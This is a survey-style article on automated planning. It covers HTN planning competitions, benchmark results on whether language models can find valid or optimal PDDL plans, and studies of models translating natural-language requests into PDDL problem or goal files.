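The 2020 planning competition covered only HTN planning, used HDDL as its language, and judged planners only on speed. HyperTensioN won the total-order track, in which all tasks have a fixed order, without using a heuristic. Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026) attribute its success to efficient recursive search and bookkeeping in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*. They add that planners like PANDA were largely absent, so the result does not show that heuristics are useless. The leading planners that year were lifted, meaning they search without first grounding the problem.

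The 2023 competition had six subtracks, and PANDA's search was part of the winning planner in each of them:

| | Total order | Partial order |
|---|---|---|
| Agile | PandaDealer | Linear-Simple |
| Satisficing | PandaDealer | Linear-Complex |
| Optimal | PandaDealer | PANDApro |

PandaDealer adds a pruning step to PANDA. It works out in advance which facts a compound task needs and which it will change, and abandons a branch early if a later task can no longer succeed. This relies on the fixed order of the tasks, which PANDA's usual heuristics ignore. *A Heuristic for Optimal Total-Order HTN Planning Based on Integer Linear Programming* uses the same information to build a heuristic, presented as the first designed for totally ordered problems.

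The two Linear planners turn a partially ordered problem into a totally ordered one, which is easier to solve, and go back to the original if the new version has no solution. But a fixed order can exclude good plans, such as the single trip for two parcels.

PandaDealer solved 545 of the total-order problems. Taitler and colleagues calculate that choosing the best planner for each domain would have solved 590. TOAD, which translates the problem into a classical one, had the best satisficing score in seven domains, two more than PandaDealer, but solved nothing in three others. HyperTensioN, the 2020 winner, did not take part, so the competition did not compare it directly with PandaDealer.

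Lifted planners remain attractive because grounding can exhaust memory before the search starts. *Learning Heuristic Functions for HTN Planning* (Höller, AAAI 2026) presented the first heuristics for hierarchical planning learned from data. The method represents a planning problem as a graph, so what it learns on some problems in a domain carries over to others of different sizes. It works on the lifted description, and the accompanying planner grounds only the part of the problem it has explored. The system was competitive with other lifted planners, though planners that ground everything first still solved more problems. Instead of learning heuristics from data, Meneguzzi and colleagues had language models write them.

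## Can a language model find a valid plan by itself?

The most direct way to use a language model for planning is to give it the domain and the problem in PDDL and ask for the plan. The model must then find the plan itself, a task that a planner such as LAMA does by search. Until 2024 the results were poor. Since then the best models have caught up with the best classical planners on one demanding set of problems, and researchers disagree about how much that shows.

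### The early failures

In *PDDL Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2022), Tom Silver and colleagues gave a model a few solved problems from a domain and asked it to write a plan for a new one. Across 18 domains, the model had a few clear successes and many failures, including in Blocksworld. They also found that the model used the ordinary meaning of the English words in the PDDL file, which a classical planner ignores.

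Most of the negative evidence came from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam et al., 2023), the group's benchmark, tests whether a model can produce a plan, find an optimal one, check a given one, and replan after something unexpected happens. Its best-known part has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Five blocks can be arranged on a table in only 501 ways, so breadth-first search solves any of these problems almost instantly. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, solved about a third of them.

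The group also disguised the problems. In "Mystery Blocksworld", picking up a block becomes "attack", taking one block off another becomes "feast", and "A is on B" becomes "A craves B". The structure stays the same, so the disguised problems are just as easy for a classical planner. Before reasoning models arrived, every language model the group tested solved fewer than 5% of them.

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Within weeks, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues tested it in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024).

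| Test | Problems | Solved by o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 600 | 97.8% |
| The same, with misleading names | 600 | 52.8% |
| The same, with random strings as names | 600 | 37.3% |
| Blocksworld, 6–20 blocks | 110 | 23.6% |

This was a large improvement on GPT-4, but it didn't last as the problems grew. Of 100 problems that had no solution, the model recognised only 27 as unsolvable and offered a plan, necessarily a wrong one, for 54. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026), in its account of this work, reports that the model solved only 10–12% of problems in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares.

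### The argument that models match patterns

In a 2024 position paper whose title begins "LLMs Can't Plan", Kambhampati and colleagues argued that a language model does something like approximate retrieval, putting together an answer that resembles the plans in its training text without working out what each action does to the state. Two observations support this. Performance collapses on Mystery Blocksworld, where the names are changed, but changing names wouldn't affect a system that reasoned from preconditions and effects. An ordinary language model also spends the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question. Planning problems can require enormous searches, which a program can't carry out if it never takes longer on a hard problem.

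Neither observation settles whether a language model can find a valid plan by itself. The drop in scores on disguised problems shows that models used the names, but they may not have relied on names alone. People would also find the disguised problems confusing. The point about computation applies only to models that answer immediately. A reasoning model can write out ten times as many steps for a hard problem as for an easy one, and o1-preview's scores suggest that this helps.

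Some researchers got good results by training a model on many solved planning problems. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky) describes a debate between these researchers and critics who held that techniques for improving a model's reasoning don't work for planning. But good results after such training don't refute the retrieval argument if the test problems resemble the training problems. A better test uses new problems that are much bigger than the usual examples.

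### 360 new problems

Corrêa and colleagues ran such a test. GPT-5 was the strongest model in their first results, posted in November 2025, and they later added newer models. They generated 45 new problems for each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, so the problems are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. The problems were far larger than those in PlanBench. Blocksworld problems had between 5 and 477 blocks, problems in Miconic, a domain about a lift, had up to 470 passengers, and LAMA's longest plan had 1,438 steps.

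Each model got one attempt per problem and no tools. The prompt contained the PDDL domain and problem, a short checklist of common mistakes, and two solved examples from other domains, Gripper and Logistics. VAL checked every answer. LAMA had to find only its first plan, because the study didn't score plan quality.

The researchers also made an obfuscated version of every problem, replacing the names of all actions, predicates and objects with random strings.

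| System | Solved, standard names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |

GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, solved none. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more problems than Scorpion Maidu and 41 more than LAMA. With random names, it solved three fewer than Scorpion Maidu but still many more than LAMA. In the first round of tests, models wrote several valid plans of more than 500 steps. A single wrong action would have made any of these plans invalid.

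The totals hide large differences between domains. The results for the 2025 models are as follows, with 45 problems in each domain.

| Domain | LAMA | GPT-5, standard | GPT-5, random | Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard | Gemini 2.5 Pro, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 21 | 12 | 21 | 28 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 38 | 33 | 38 | 25 |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 | 28 | 23 | 9 |
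| Rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 15 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Spanner | 15 | 45 | 38 | 30 | 39 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 | 21 | 22 | 27 |

GPT-5 matched LAMA overall only because of its results in two domains, Spanner and Childsnack, which is about making sandwiches for children with allergies. In the other six domains, GPT-5 solved 122 problems and LAMA solved 171.

The Spanner domain shows why a language model can beat a planner. A worker collects spanners along a path to a gate, then uses them to tighten nuts there. Each spanner works only once, and the worker can't go back. In the delete relaxation, spanners never wear out, so one spanner can tighten every nut and LAMA's heuristics don't reward collecting more. A person reading the domain would quickly conclude that the worker should pick up every spanner. GPT-5 solved all 45 problems, so it presumably found this rule or something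 equivalent.

Planners still do better when a problem is long or needs substantial search. Gemini 3.1 Pro remained behind them in Miconic, Rovers and Sokoban, and in Transport with standard names, where it solved 30 problems and the best planner solved 33. Miconic is conceptually trivial, because the lift can fetch each passenger in turn. LAMA solved all 45 problems, and a model that fails here has most likely lost track of the hundreds of people and floors. Sokoban is hard because pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, and a player has to anticipate this.

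Combining the two approaches looks attractive because their strengths differ so much. Choosing the better of LAMA and GPT-5 in each domain would have solved 254 problems with standard names, about 50 more than either alone and more than any single system in the study.

### Do the disguised problems still test reasoning?

Disguising the names in a problem hurts the models' results less than it used to. DeepSeek R1 solved 41% fewer problems when they were disguised and GPT-5 solved 26% fewer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved only 6% fewer. Gemini 2.5 Pro even did better on disguised problems in Blocksworld, Spanner, Transport and Rovers. Each model had a single attempt per problem, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote much longer reasoning on disguised problems, which suggests that it was compensating for the missing names.

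These results are hard to reconcile with the strong version of the retrieval argument. When a plan is made of random strings, the training text contains no example for the language model to imitate, and the model can only tell which string should follow which by using the preconditions and effects.

However, Corrêa and colleagues found evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised some of the disguised domains. This is possible because renaming doesn't change a domain's structure. Blocksworld, for example, has four actions with a distinctive pattern of preconditions, and anyone who knows the domain well could recognise it from that pattern. A model that does so can translate the strings back into blocks and use what it has learned about stacking them. It still has to write a correct plan for a new problem, often a long one, so recognition alone doesn't explain the result. But all eight domains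 are well known and described on the web, so success on them, even in disguise, is weaker evidence about how a model would do in a domain that nobody has written about.

*3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026), the call for papers for a June 2026 ICAPS workshop, still described planning as "one of the last bastions that remain standing" as language models transform AI research. That is right about guarantees, since Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 standard problems and nobody would have known which without VAL. But the 2024 claim has turned out to be wrong as a prediction that language models could not solve large planning problems unaided.

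### What it costs

LAMA ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory. Corrêa and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. The companies behind GPT-5 and Gemini don't disclose what hardware the models run on. The GPT-5 tests cost about $100 and the DeepSeek tests about $9.

The comparison is in one sense unfair to the planners, which had a tiny fraction of the computing power. But more might not have helped them much. Each extra parcel can multiply the search space by 11, so ten times as much computing may not be enough to handle even one more. For anyone who has a correct PDDL description of an ordinary problem, it still makes sense to try a planner first, because it takes very little computing and every plan it returns is valid.

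### Valid plans and short plans

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, work from Google DeepMind, examined whether Gemini 3 Pro, the predecessor of Gemini 3.1 Pro, finds the shortest one. They built Blocksworld problems in which a few target blocks, each in a different tower, have to end up in one new stack. Every block above a target takes two actions to move to the table, and every target except the lowest takes two more to pick up and stack. If $T$ is the set of targets and $\mathrm{depth}(b)$ the number of blocks on top of $b$, the shortest plan has

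$$C_{\text{opt}} = \sum_{b \in T} 2 \cdot \mathrm{depth}(b) + 2(|T| - 1)$$

actions. In one of their problems there are 50 blocks in six towers and the goal is to have block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16, so the shortest plan has $14 + 6 + 2 = 22$ actions. The PDDL file lists the facts in random order, so a reader first has to piece the towers together from statements such as "block 34 is on block 3".

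LAMA solved problems with up to about 25 targets, and A* with an admissible heuristic solved no problems. Gemini 3 Pro produced shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 targets. Bohnet and colleagues write that the model follows the optimum "with near-perfect precision", but their results are weaker than that. On the set in which the number of targets grows, about 58% of its plans were valid and 21% were shortest, so most of its valid plans were longer than necessary. With two targets in each tower, the share of shortest plans fell to 10%, and valid plans were typically 25–35% too long. LAMA and A* had only 60 seconds per problem, compared with 30 minutes for the planners in the study by Corrêa and colleagues.

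This work is consistent with the larger study. Because the targets are in separate towers, the problem splits into independent parts, and a simple procedure (clear each target, then stack) solves it without search. Gemini 3 Pro appears to find that procedure, whereas LAMA keeps exploring combinations.

Bohnet and colleagues also found that, when the model's plan was successful, it had written about 47 tokens of working for each step of the shortest plan, whether the plan was short or long. If the model had been trying out many alternatives, the amount of working should have grown much faster than the plan. The steady rate suggests that it was carrying out a procedure step by step and keeping track of the state. This lies between Kambhampati's retrieval and a planner's search, and it explains why a model can do well in Spanner and badly in Sokoban.

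The researchers rewrote the problems as operations on a graph, with a root node in place of the table, to see how much the model relied on knowing about blocks. Gemini 3 Pro still found shortest plans, but it began to fail at around 90 targets and failed consistently after 150.

### Counting squares in a corridor

Other results from 2026 look much worse for language models. Monti and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-oss 120B and a version of GPT-5 (labelled GPT-5-mini in most of their results) on very simple Sokoban puzzles, in which the player walks up to a single box in a straight corridor and pushes it to the goal. The puzzles covered 20 corridor lengths, from 5 to 100 squares, in four orientations, and each model tried every puzzle eight times. Performance declined steadily once a solution needed more than about 25 moves.

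Monti and colleagues blame counting. They drew the corridors with keyboard characters, so a model had to work out from a long row of identical symbols how many moves to make. If it has a small chance $p$ of slipping at each square, its chance of getting a corridor of length $\ell$ right is about

$$(1 - p)^{\ell}.$$

A model with a 3% chance of a slip at each step would succeed on 47% of corridors of length 25 and 5% of corridors of length 100. In many failed attempts, the models repeated the same move or line of reasoning until they ran out of tokens. Some answers also put the player on the goal square, which is possible only by walking through the box.

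Corrêa and colleagues also tested DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5, which solved some Sokoban problems with many boxes. A PDDL file names every square and separate statements list which squares are adjacent, so the model doesn't have to count squares. The corridor test therefore mainly measures how well a model reads a picture made of characters. That ability matters when someone gives a model a map instead of a formal description, but it doesn't limit planning in PDDL.

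### Two abilities

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, investigated why models do well on some planning tasks and badly on others. They used ACPBench-Hard, which has 1,040 questions about 13 PDDL domains. Some questions cover a single step, such as which actions are possible now or what the state will be after an action. Others cover the whole problem, such as whether a fact can ever become true or which facts are landmarks, meaning they must be true at some point in every plan. None of the questions asks for a whole plan.

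The researchers then fitted statistical models of the kind that examiners use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The best fit assumed two separate abilities. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are a model's abilities and $b_1$ and $b_2$ a question's difficulties, the chance of a correct answer is

$$p = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1) \cdot \sigma(\theta_2 - b_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

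Because the two factors multiply, a high chance on one can't make up for a low chance on the other. A model with a 90% chance on the first and a 20% chance on the second gets the question right 18% of the time.

The first ability, which covers single steps, improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The second, which covers what can be reached and what every plan must include, hardly improved with either. The average score was 3% on questions about which actions can ever become possible. Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 57% of the questions about reachable facts. Its score rose to 70% when the researchers gave it a complete and correct list of what was reachable, but fell to 35% when it had to write its own program to produce the list, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly.

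The researchers tested only open models with at most 27 billion parameters, not the leading commercial systems. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion, and the second ability may well improve at that size. Writing a plan doesn't always require it either. For example, a model can plan to collect spanners along a path without listing all reachable states. The ability does matter in Sokoban, where one has to know which squares a box can still reach, and Sokoban is one of the domains where Gemini 3.1 Pro trails the planners. This suggests a link, but no experiment has tested it.

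### How much do names matter?

The PlanBench group compared real names with fully disguised ones. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a quarter of the predicates and actions in the same 40 Blocksworld problems, then half, and so on. They tested only Qwen 2.5-72B, an ordinary language model from 2024.

| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
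|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

Only the names changed, so they must have caused the loss. The model always attempted a plan, but more and more of its actions were malformed or impossible at that point in the plan. The numbers are small. The count of solved problems fell from 27 to 16, and the slight recovery at the end is a single problem. All 40 problems were also easy, each solvable in at most 12 steps, and the model's answers were limited to 2,048 tokens.

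The experiment confirms the older findings for an older kind of model. It is consistent with the study by Corrêa and colleagues, who also found losses from renaming. Those losses range from 41% for DeepSeek R1 to 6% for the Gemini models, so a result for Qwen 2.5 is weak evidence about the best current models. Debnath and colleagues introduce their work by stating that frontier models solve fewer than 3% of standard PDDL problems, but they cite a source from 2023.

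A common problem in this literature is that new papers test old models. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) uses VAL and includes problems without a solution, which is useful given how o1-preview handled them. But its four models include GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. The shortest plans for its problems have up to 63 steps, though plan length is a poor guide to difficulty for any model. A long plan in Gripper, a domain about a robot carrying balls between rooms, repeats one simple pattern, while a short Blocksworld plan can require a careful choice of which goal to achieve first. A model that manages 500 steps in one domain may therefore fail at 20 in another.

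### Newer models

Several stronger models have come out since Gemini 3.1 Pro. In October 2026, Cheng and Ling (2026, *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*) tested seven models on puzzles in which numbered tiles slide around a 4×4 board with one empty square. The rules were in plain language, not PDDL. As in the study by Corrêa and colleagues, each model had to write its whole plan in one response without tools. Each model tried 320 boards three times each, and the shortest solutions to these boards had 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves.

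| Model | Reached the goal | Shortest plan | Extra moves when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 26.7% | 8.3 |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 9.7 |
| Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 13.0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 0% | 30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0% | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 0% | 19.1 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 19.8 |

OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 solved every board in all three attempts. They also solved all 80 boards in a harder set that needed 50 or 60 moves. The weaker models rarely broke the rules. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's 158 failures, 142 were legal sequences that ended in the wrong position. Its successful plans were much longer than necessary. Luna and Haiku made fewer extra moves, partly because more of their successes were on boards with short solutions. Even so, at each of the four solution lengths, their successful plans were closer to the shortest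 possible than Sol's and Sonnet's.

The prompt asked for a shortest plan, but even the best models usually produced longer ones. On the harder set, Astra's plans were on average 71 moves too long. These particular boards are easy for a classical planner. Cheng and Ling added up how far each tile was from its place. One move shifts one tile by one square, so it lowers this sum by at most one, which makes the sum an admissible heuristic. To be certain of the shortest length, they kept only boards with a solution of exactly that length. A* with this heuristic would never explore a move that takes a tile further from its place, because the estimated total would then exceed the known optimum. The models apparently had no such rule, and they found a solution every time but usually with unnecessary moves.

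*MindTopo* (2026), published a month earlier, reports less favourable results on puzzles about knots, enclosures and other spatial relations. GPT-6 Astra solved 49.8% of the planning tasks on average, the highest average of any model tested. It solved 82% of the easy tasks and 18% of the hard ones, while people solved nearly all of the easy ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had outscored Scorpion Maidu on the competition domains, averaged 4.2%.

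## Can a language model turn a request into a PDDL problem?

A language model can write the input for a classical planner, which then does the search. In the simplest version, a person writes the domain file in advance, and the model turns a request in ordinary English into the problem file, or only into its goal.

### LLM+P

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, gave this approach its best-known form. Their system works in four steps.

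1. A person supplies the domain file and one example, which consists of a simple problem described in English and the matching PDDL problem file.
2. GPT-4 reads the example and an English description of a new problem, and writes a problem file.
3. Fast Downward takes the domain file and the new problem file and searches for a plan.
4. GPT-4 translates the plan back into English, or a robot carries it out.

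Without the example, GPT-4 wrote a Blocksworld file that contained an invented predicate, `empty`, and left out the fact that the bottom block was on the table. None of the files it wrote without an example, in any of seven domains, led to a plan.

Three years later, *DUPLEX* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison using GPT-4o on the same domains plus Visitall, in which a robot has to visit locations on a grid. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, out of 20 per domain.

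| Domain | GPT-4 alone (2023) | LLM+P with GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4o alone (2026) | LLM+P with GPT-4o (2026) | DUPLEX (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Blocksworld | 30 | 90 | 30 | 90 | 100 |
| Floortile | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 85 |
| Grippers | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Storage | 25 | 85 | 0 | 85 | 100 |
| Termes | 0 | 20 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Tyreworld | 15 | 90 | 15 | 90 | 100 |
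| Visitall | | | 0 | 5 | 95 |

Most of LLM+P's failures came from missing facts. In Floortile, for example, GPT-4 left out which tiles were connected, so the planner could not move the robots. The better result for Termes in 2026 may have little to do with the model, because Hua and colleagues also raised the planner's time limit from 200 seconds to 500. Even the rerun probably understates what current models can do, because it used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

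DUPLEX uses a small language model, Qwen3-8B, only to fill in a form that lists the objects, initial facts and goals. An ordinary script then turns the form into PDDL, which rules out syntax errors. If the planner finds no plan, GPT-4o reads the error message and corrects the file. In its developers' tests, DUPLEX solved 97.5% of the problems on average, compared with 71.9% for LLM+P and 11.9% for GPT-4o planning alone.

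Leaving the search to a planner can also lower a plan's cost. Liu and colleagues asked a home robot to take a mustard bottle to the pantry and throw away an empty soup can on the way. GPT-4's plan made a separate trip for the can and had a cost of 31. The planner found a plan with a cost of 22, in which the robot dealt with the can on its way to the pantry.

### Solvable but wrong

A generated problem file is parseable if a program can read it as PDDL, solvable if a plan exists for it, and correct if it describes the problem the person meant. According to *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024), earlier work, including LLM+P, checked only whether a planner could solve the generated file.

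The truck and parcel example shows why that isn't enough. The truck is at depot A, the parcel is at depot B, and a dispatcher types "bring the parcel back to A". A language model might write any of the following five files.

| Problem file | Parseable | Solvable | Correct | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bracket is missing | no | no | no | none |
| The initial state omits `(truck-at truck1 a)` | yes | no | no | none |
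| The goal is `(truck-at truck1 a)` | yes | yes | no | empty |
| The goal is `(and (in parcel1 truck1) (truck-at truck1 a))` | yes | yes | no | drive, load, drive |
| The goal is `(parcel-at parcel1 a)` | yes | yes | yes | drive, load, drive, unload |

If the goal is `(truck-at truck1 a)`, it already holds at the start, so the planner returns the empty plan. VAL accepts this plan because it checks it against the same faulty file. A sound planner guarantees that its plan is valid for the file it received, and an optimal planner also guarantees that no valid plan is shorter, but neither guarantee covers the step from the dispatcher's sentence to the file.

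A missing bracket or an unsolvable file at least produces an error message. A dispatcher would probably notice an empty plan, but might well overlook a missing `unload` in a schedule with a hundred deliveries. Automatic repair doesn't necessarily catch such mistakes. DUPLEX, for example, starts its repairs only when planning fails, so it could restore the missing fact about the truck but would not correct either wrong goal.

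### Checking what a file means

Testing whether a file is correct requires a reference file and a way to compare the two. Equivalent files can list the same facts in a different order or use different names for the objects, so Zuo and colleagues compare graphs of the files rather than their text. Every object and every fact is a node, and each fact has labelled links to its objects. For example, the fact `(parcel-at parcel1 a)` has a link to `parcel1` as its first argument and to `a` as its second. Two files match if their objects can be paired up so that all the facts and links correspond.

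Goals need an extra step because a goal may leave out facts that follow from it. If there are only three blocks and the goal is to have b1 on b2 and b2 on b3, then b3 must be on the table, b1 must be clear and the robot's hand must be empty. A file that lists these three facts has the same meaning as one that doesn't. The program therefore adds every fact that is true in all reachable goal states before it compares the graphs. Some requests, such as "make a tower of three blocks", also leave open which objects to use, and the program then accepts any choice of blocks. Zuo and colleagues prove that the method declares two files equivalent exactly when they describe the same problem.

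Adding the implied facts efficiently takes special code for each domain, so Planetarium covers only Blocksworld, Gripper and a simplified Floortile. *PDDLCoder* (2026), whose system also writes the domain, avoids the comparison by running the resulting plan in a simulation of the intended domain.

Planetarium has 145,918 pairs, each made up of a description and a problem file. Of the files that GPT-4o wrote for its test problems, 96.1% were parseable and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. About three out of four solvable files described the wrong problem. The best result, 34.2% correct, came from a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that the researchers had trained on the task.

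The models misunderstood the descriptions less badly than this gap suggests. The Blocksworld and Gripper domains in the benchmark have no types, but the models kept adding them, probably because many published versions of these domains use them. Scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake. Descriptions that summarise a state, such as a request to turn every stack upside down, were harder because the model has to work out which block ends up on which.

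### Newer models and automatic repair

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on samples of about 60 problems. The system accepts a problem file if it parses, fits the domain, yields a plan that VAL confirms, and matches the description according to a language model acting as critic. Otherwise the model that wrote the file gets feedback and can try again, with at most three attempts in total. The researchers then compared the final files with reference files that the system had not seen. The results below are for prompts with one worked example.

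| Model | Planetarium: accepted | Planetarium: correct | PDDL 2.1: accepted | PDDL 2.1: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58% | 42% | 73% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 98% | 97% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 22% |

On Planetarium's domains, the PDDL problems that strong models write are now correct almost as often as they are solvable. The sampled problems were small, with at most 19 objects.

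The PDDL 2.1 problems, which involve numbers or durations, are harder to interpret. An exact match requires the same objects, initial state, goal and quantity to optimise as the reference, apart from object names. A file can fail this test and still be a fair reading of the description. In three classical domains (Depot, Logistics and Satellite), a single worked example raised GPT-5.5's exact matches from 67% to 98%, so most of its earlier mismatches were probably differences of convention. With PDDL 2.1 an example hardly helped, and some of the errors were real, such as leaving out starting values or the quantity to minimise. If a dispatcher asks for the route that uses the least fuel and the file doesn't specify that fuel should be minimised, the planner will return a valid plan that may waste fuel.

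The critic is the only part of the system that can catch a solvable file with the wrong meaning, and it was not reliable. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. Nine of the 12 files it accepted were faithful to the description, but so were eight of the 12 it rejected, so its verdict gave almost no information about whether a file was right. With GPT-4.1 mini as both writer and critic and no worked example, repair lowered the share of exact matches in the three classical domains from 67% to 57%, presumably because the model changed files that had been right.

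Whether translation still beats direct planning depends on the model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes a system that appears to write the domain as well as the problem. GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of four PlanBench sets with this system and did much worse by itself. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% with or without it. Small models gained more from the system.

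### Requests from game testers

Sometimes the model needs to write only the goal. The company Filuta AI uses planning to test video games. Someone writes the domain once per game, software reads the initial state from the game itself, and a tester describes what to test. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 natural-language goals from the company's employees, covering four games and four competition domains. More than half came from people who had no experience with PDDL and had not seen the domains.

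Half of the goals were impossible to express in the given domain, and the right answer was to say so. One tester wanted to eliminate two bots within ten seconds, but the domain had no clock. Another wanted to hide under a staircase. In the delivery domain, "Deliver the parcel to A before noon" would also be impossible to express. A model that drops "before noon" writes a goal that parses and has a plan but doesn't match the request.

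Six models from 2025 each tried every goal once.

| Model | Correct | Wrote a goal for an inexpressible request | Rejected an expressible request | Invalid syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 93% | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 4 | 2 | 0 |

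The best model made four mistakes and the worst made seven, so the ranking means little. The most common mistake was writing a goal when none was possible. For four of the models, the errors in the table leave one or two wrong answers unexplained. These were presumably goals that parsed but meant something other than what was requested.

The models probably did so well partly because the task was narrow. They were given the domain and didn't have to write an initial state. The goals from the competition domains also spell out nearly every fact, down to which car should stand behind which. Balyo and colleagues did not check the models' explanations for rejecting requests, so a model could get credit for rejecting a goal for a bad reason.

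An early version of the prompt included the whole problem file, but accuracy dropped when the file was long, so the researchers replaced the file with a list of objects. They also added a list of reasons why a goal might be inexpressible, because the models too often wrote one anyway.

### What people leave unsaid

Requests in everyday language leave out facts that seem obvious but that a planner needs. Hua and colleagues tested this with household tasks such as laying a table. A person knows that a running microwave has its door closed, but the planner can use this fact only if the problem file includes it. LLM+P solved 20.0% of these tasks, fewer than the 27.2% that GPT-4o solved by planning directly. DUPLEX solved 83.5%, compared with 50.9% for its small model without the repair step. Such a missing fact tends to make the problem unsolvable, and that kind of error triggers a repair.

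Unstated goals are harder to catch because the file remains solvable without them. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, give the example of a customer who asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but the chatbot pays at once from the current account and causes an overdraft.

To study such cases, they deleted some of the goals from 500 problems in five competition domains. The language model saw the remaining goals and the person's intended plan, which rested on mistaken beliefs about the initial state, and had to list everything the person wanted. None of the models asked a question unless told to. The strongest, Qwen3.5-27B, found 75% of the hidden goals in the Rovers domain, but only 52% of its lists there were complete and free of extra goals. In the Satellite domain, 12% of its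 lists met that standard.

Telling the models to ask questions had mixed results. A second language model, which knew the goals, answered in the person's place. In Blocksworld, the share of completely correct lists from Gemma 4 26B rose from 13% to 42%. In Rovers, Qwen's share fell from 52% to 37%. Across all domains, Qwen added unwanted goals to about a third of its answers, up from about a tenth. Some of the answers it received were wrong or misleading, so a human might have helped more. The study used only open models of moderate size, so stronger models may do better.

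### Thousands of objects

A longer problem file gives the model more chances to leave something out. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested small open models in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*. As problems grew from 10 to 40 objects, the overlap between the facts in the generated and reference files fell from about 50% to 26%. A typical mistake was omitting one road link in a logistics problem, so that the truck could not reach the parcel.

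Stronger models can write much longer files correctly. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, tested Blocksworld problems with up to 100 blocks. Gemini 3 Flash translated all of them correctly, but it solved at most 20% of the 30-block problems when it had to plan by itself. Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from 2024, got only 30% of the translations right at 100 blocks. Most of its faulty files had extra initial facts or missing goals. When the researchers gave it one sentence at a time and combined the results, it got every translation right.

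In these tests, as in most benchmarks, each phrase of the description corresponds to one fact in the file. People with large problems rarely write that way. A warehouse manager might write "parcels 1 to 500 are at depot B; bring them all to A", which takes a few seconds to type but requires 500 initial facts and 500 goals. Jiang, Huang and colleagues had the language model write a short program that produces the problem file. For the manager's request, the main part would look like this:

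```
for i in range(1, 501):
    init.append(f"(parcel-at parcel{i} b)")
    goal.append(f"(parcel-at parcel{i} a)")
```

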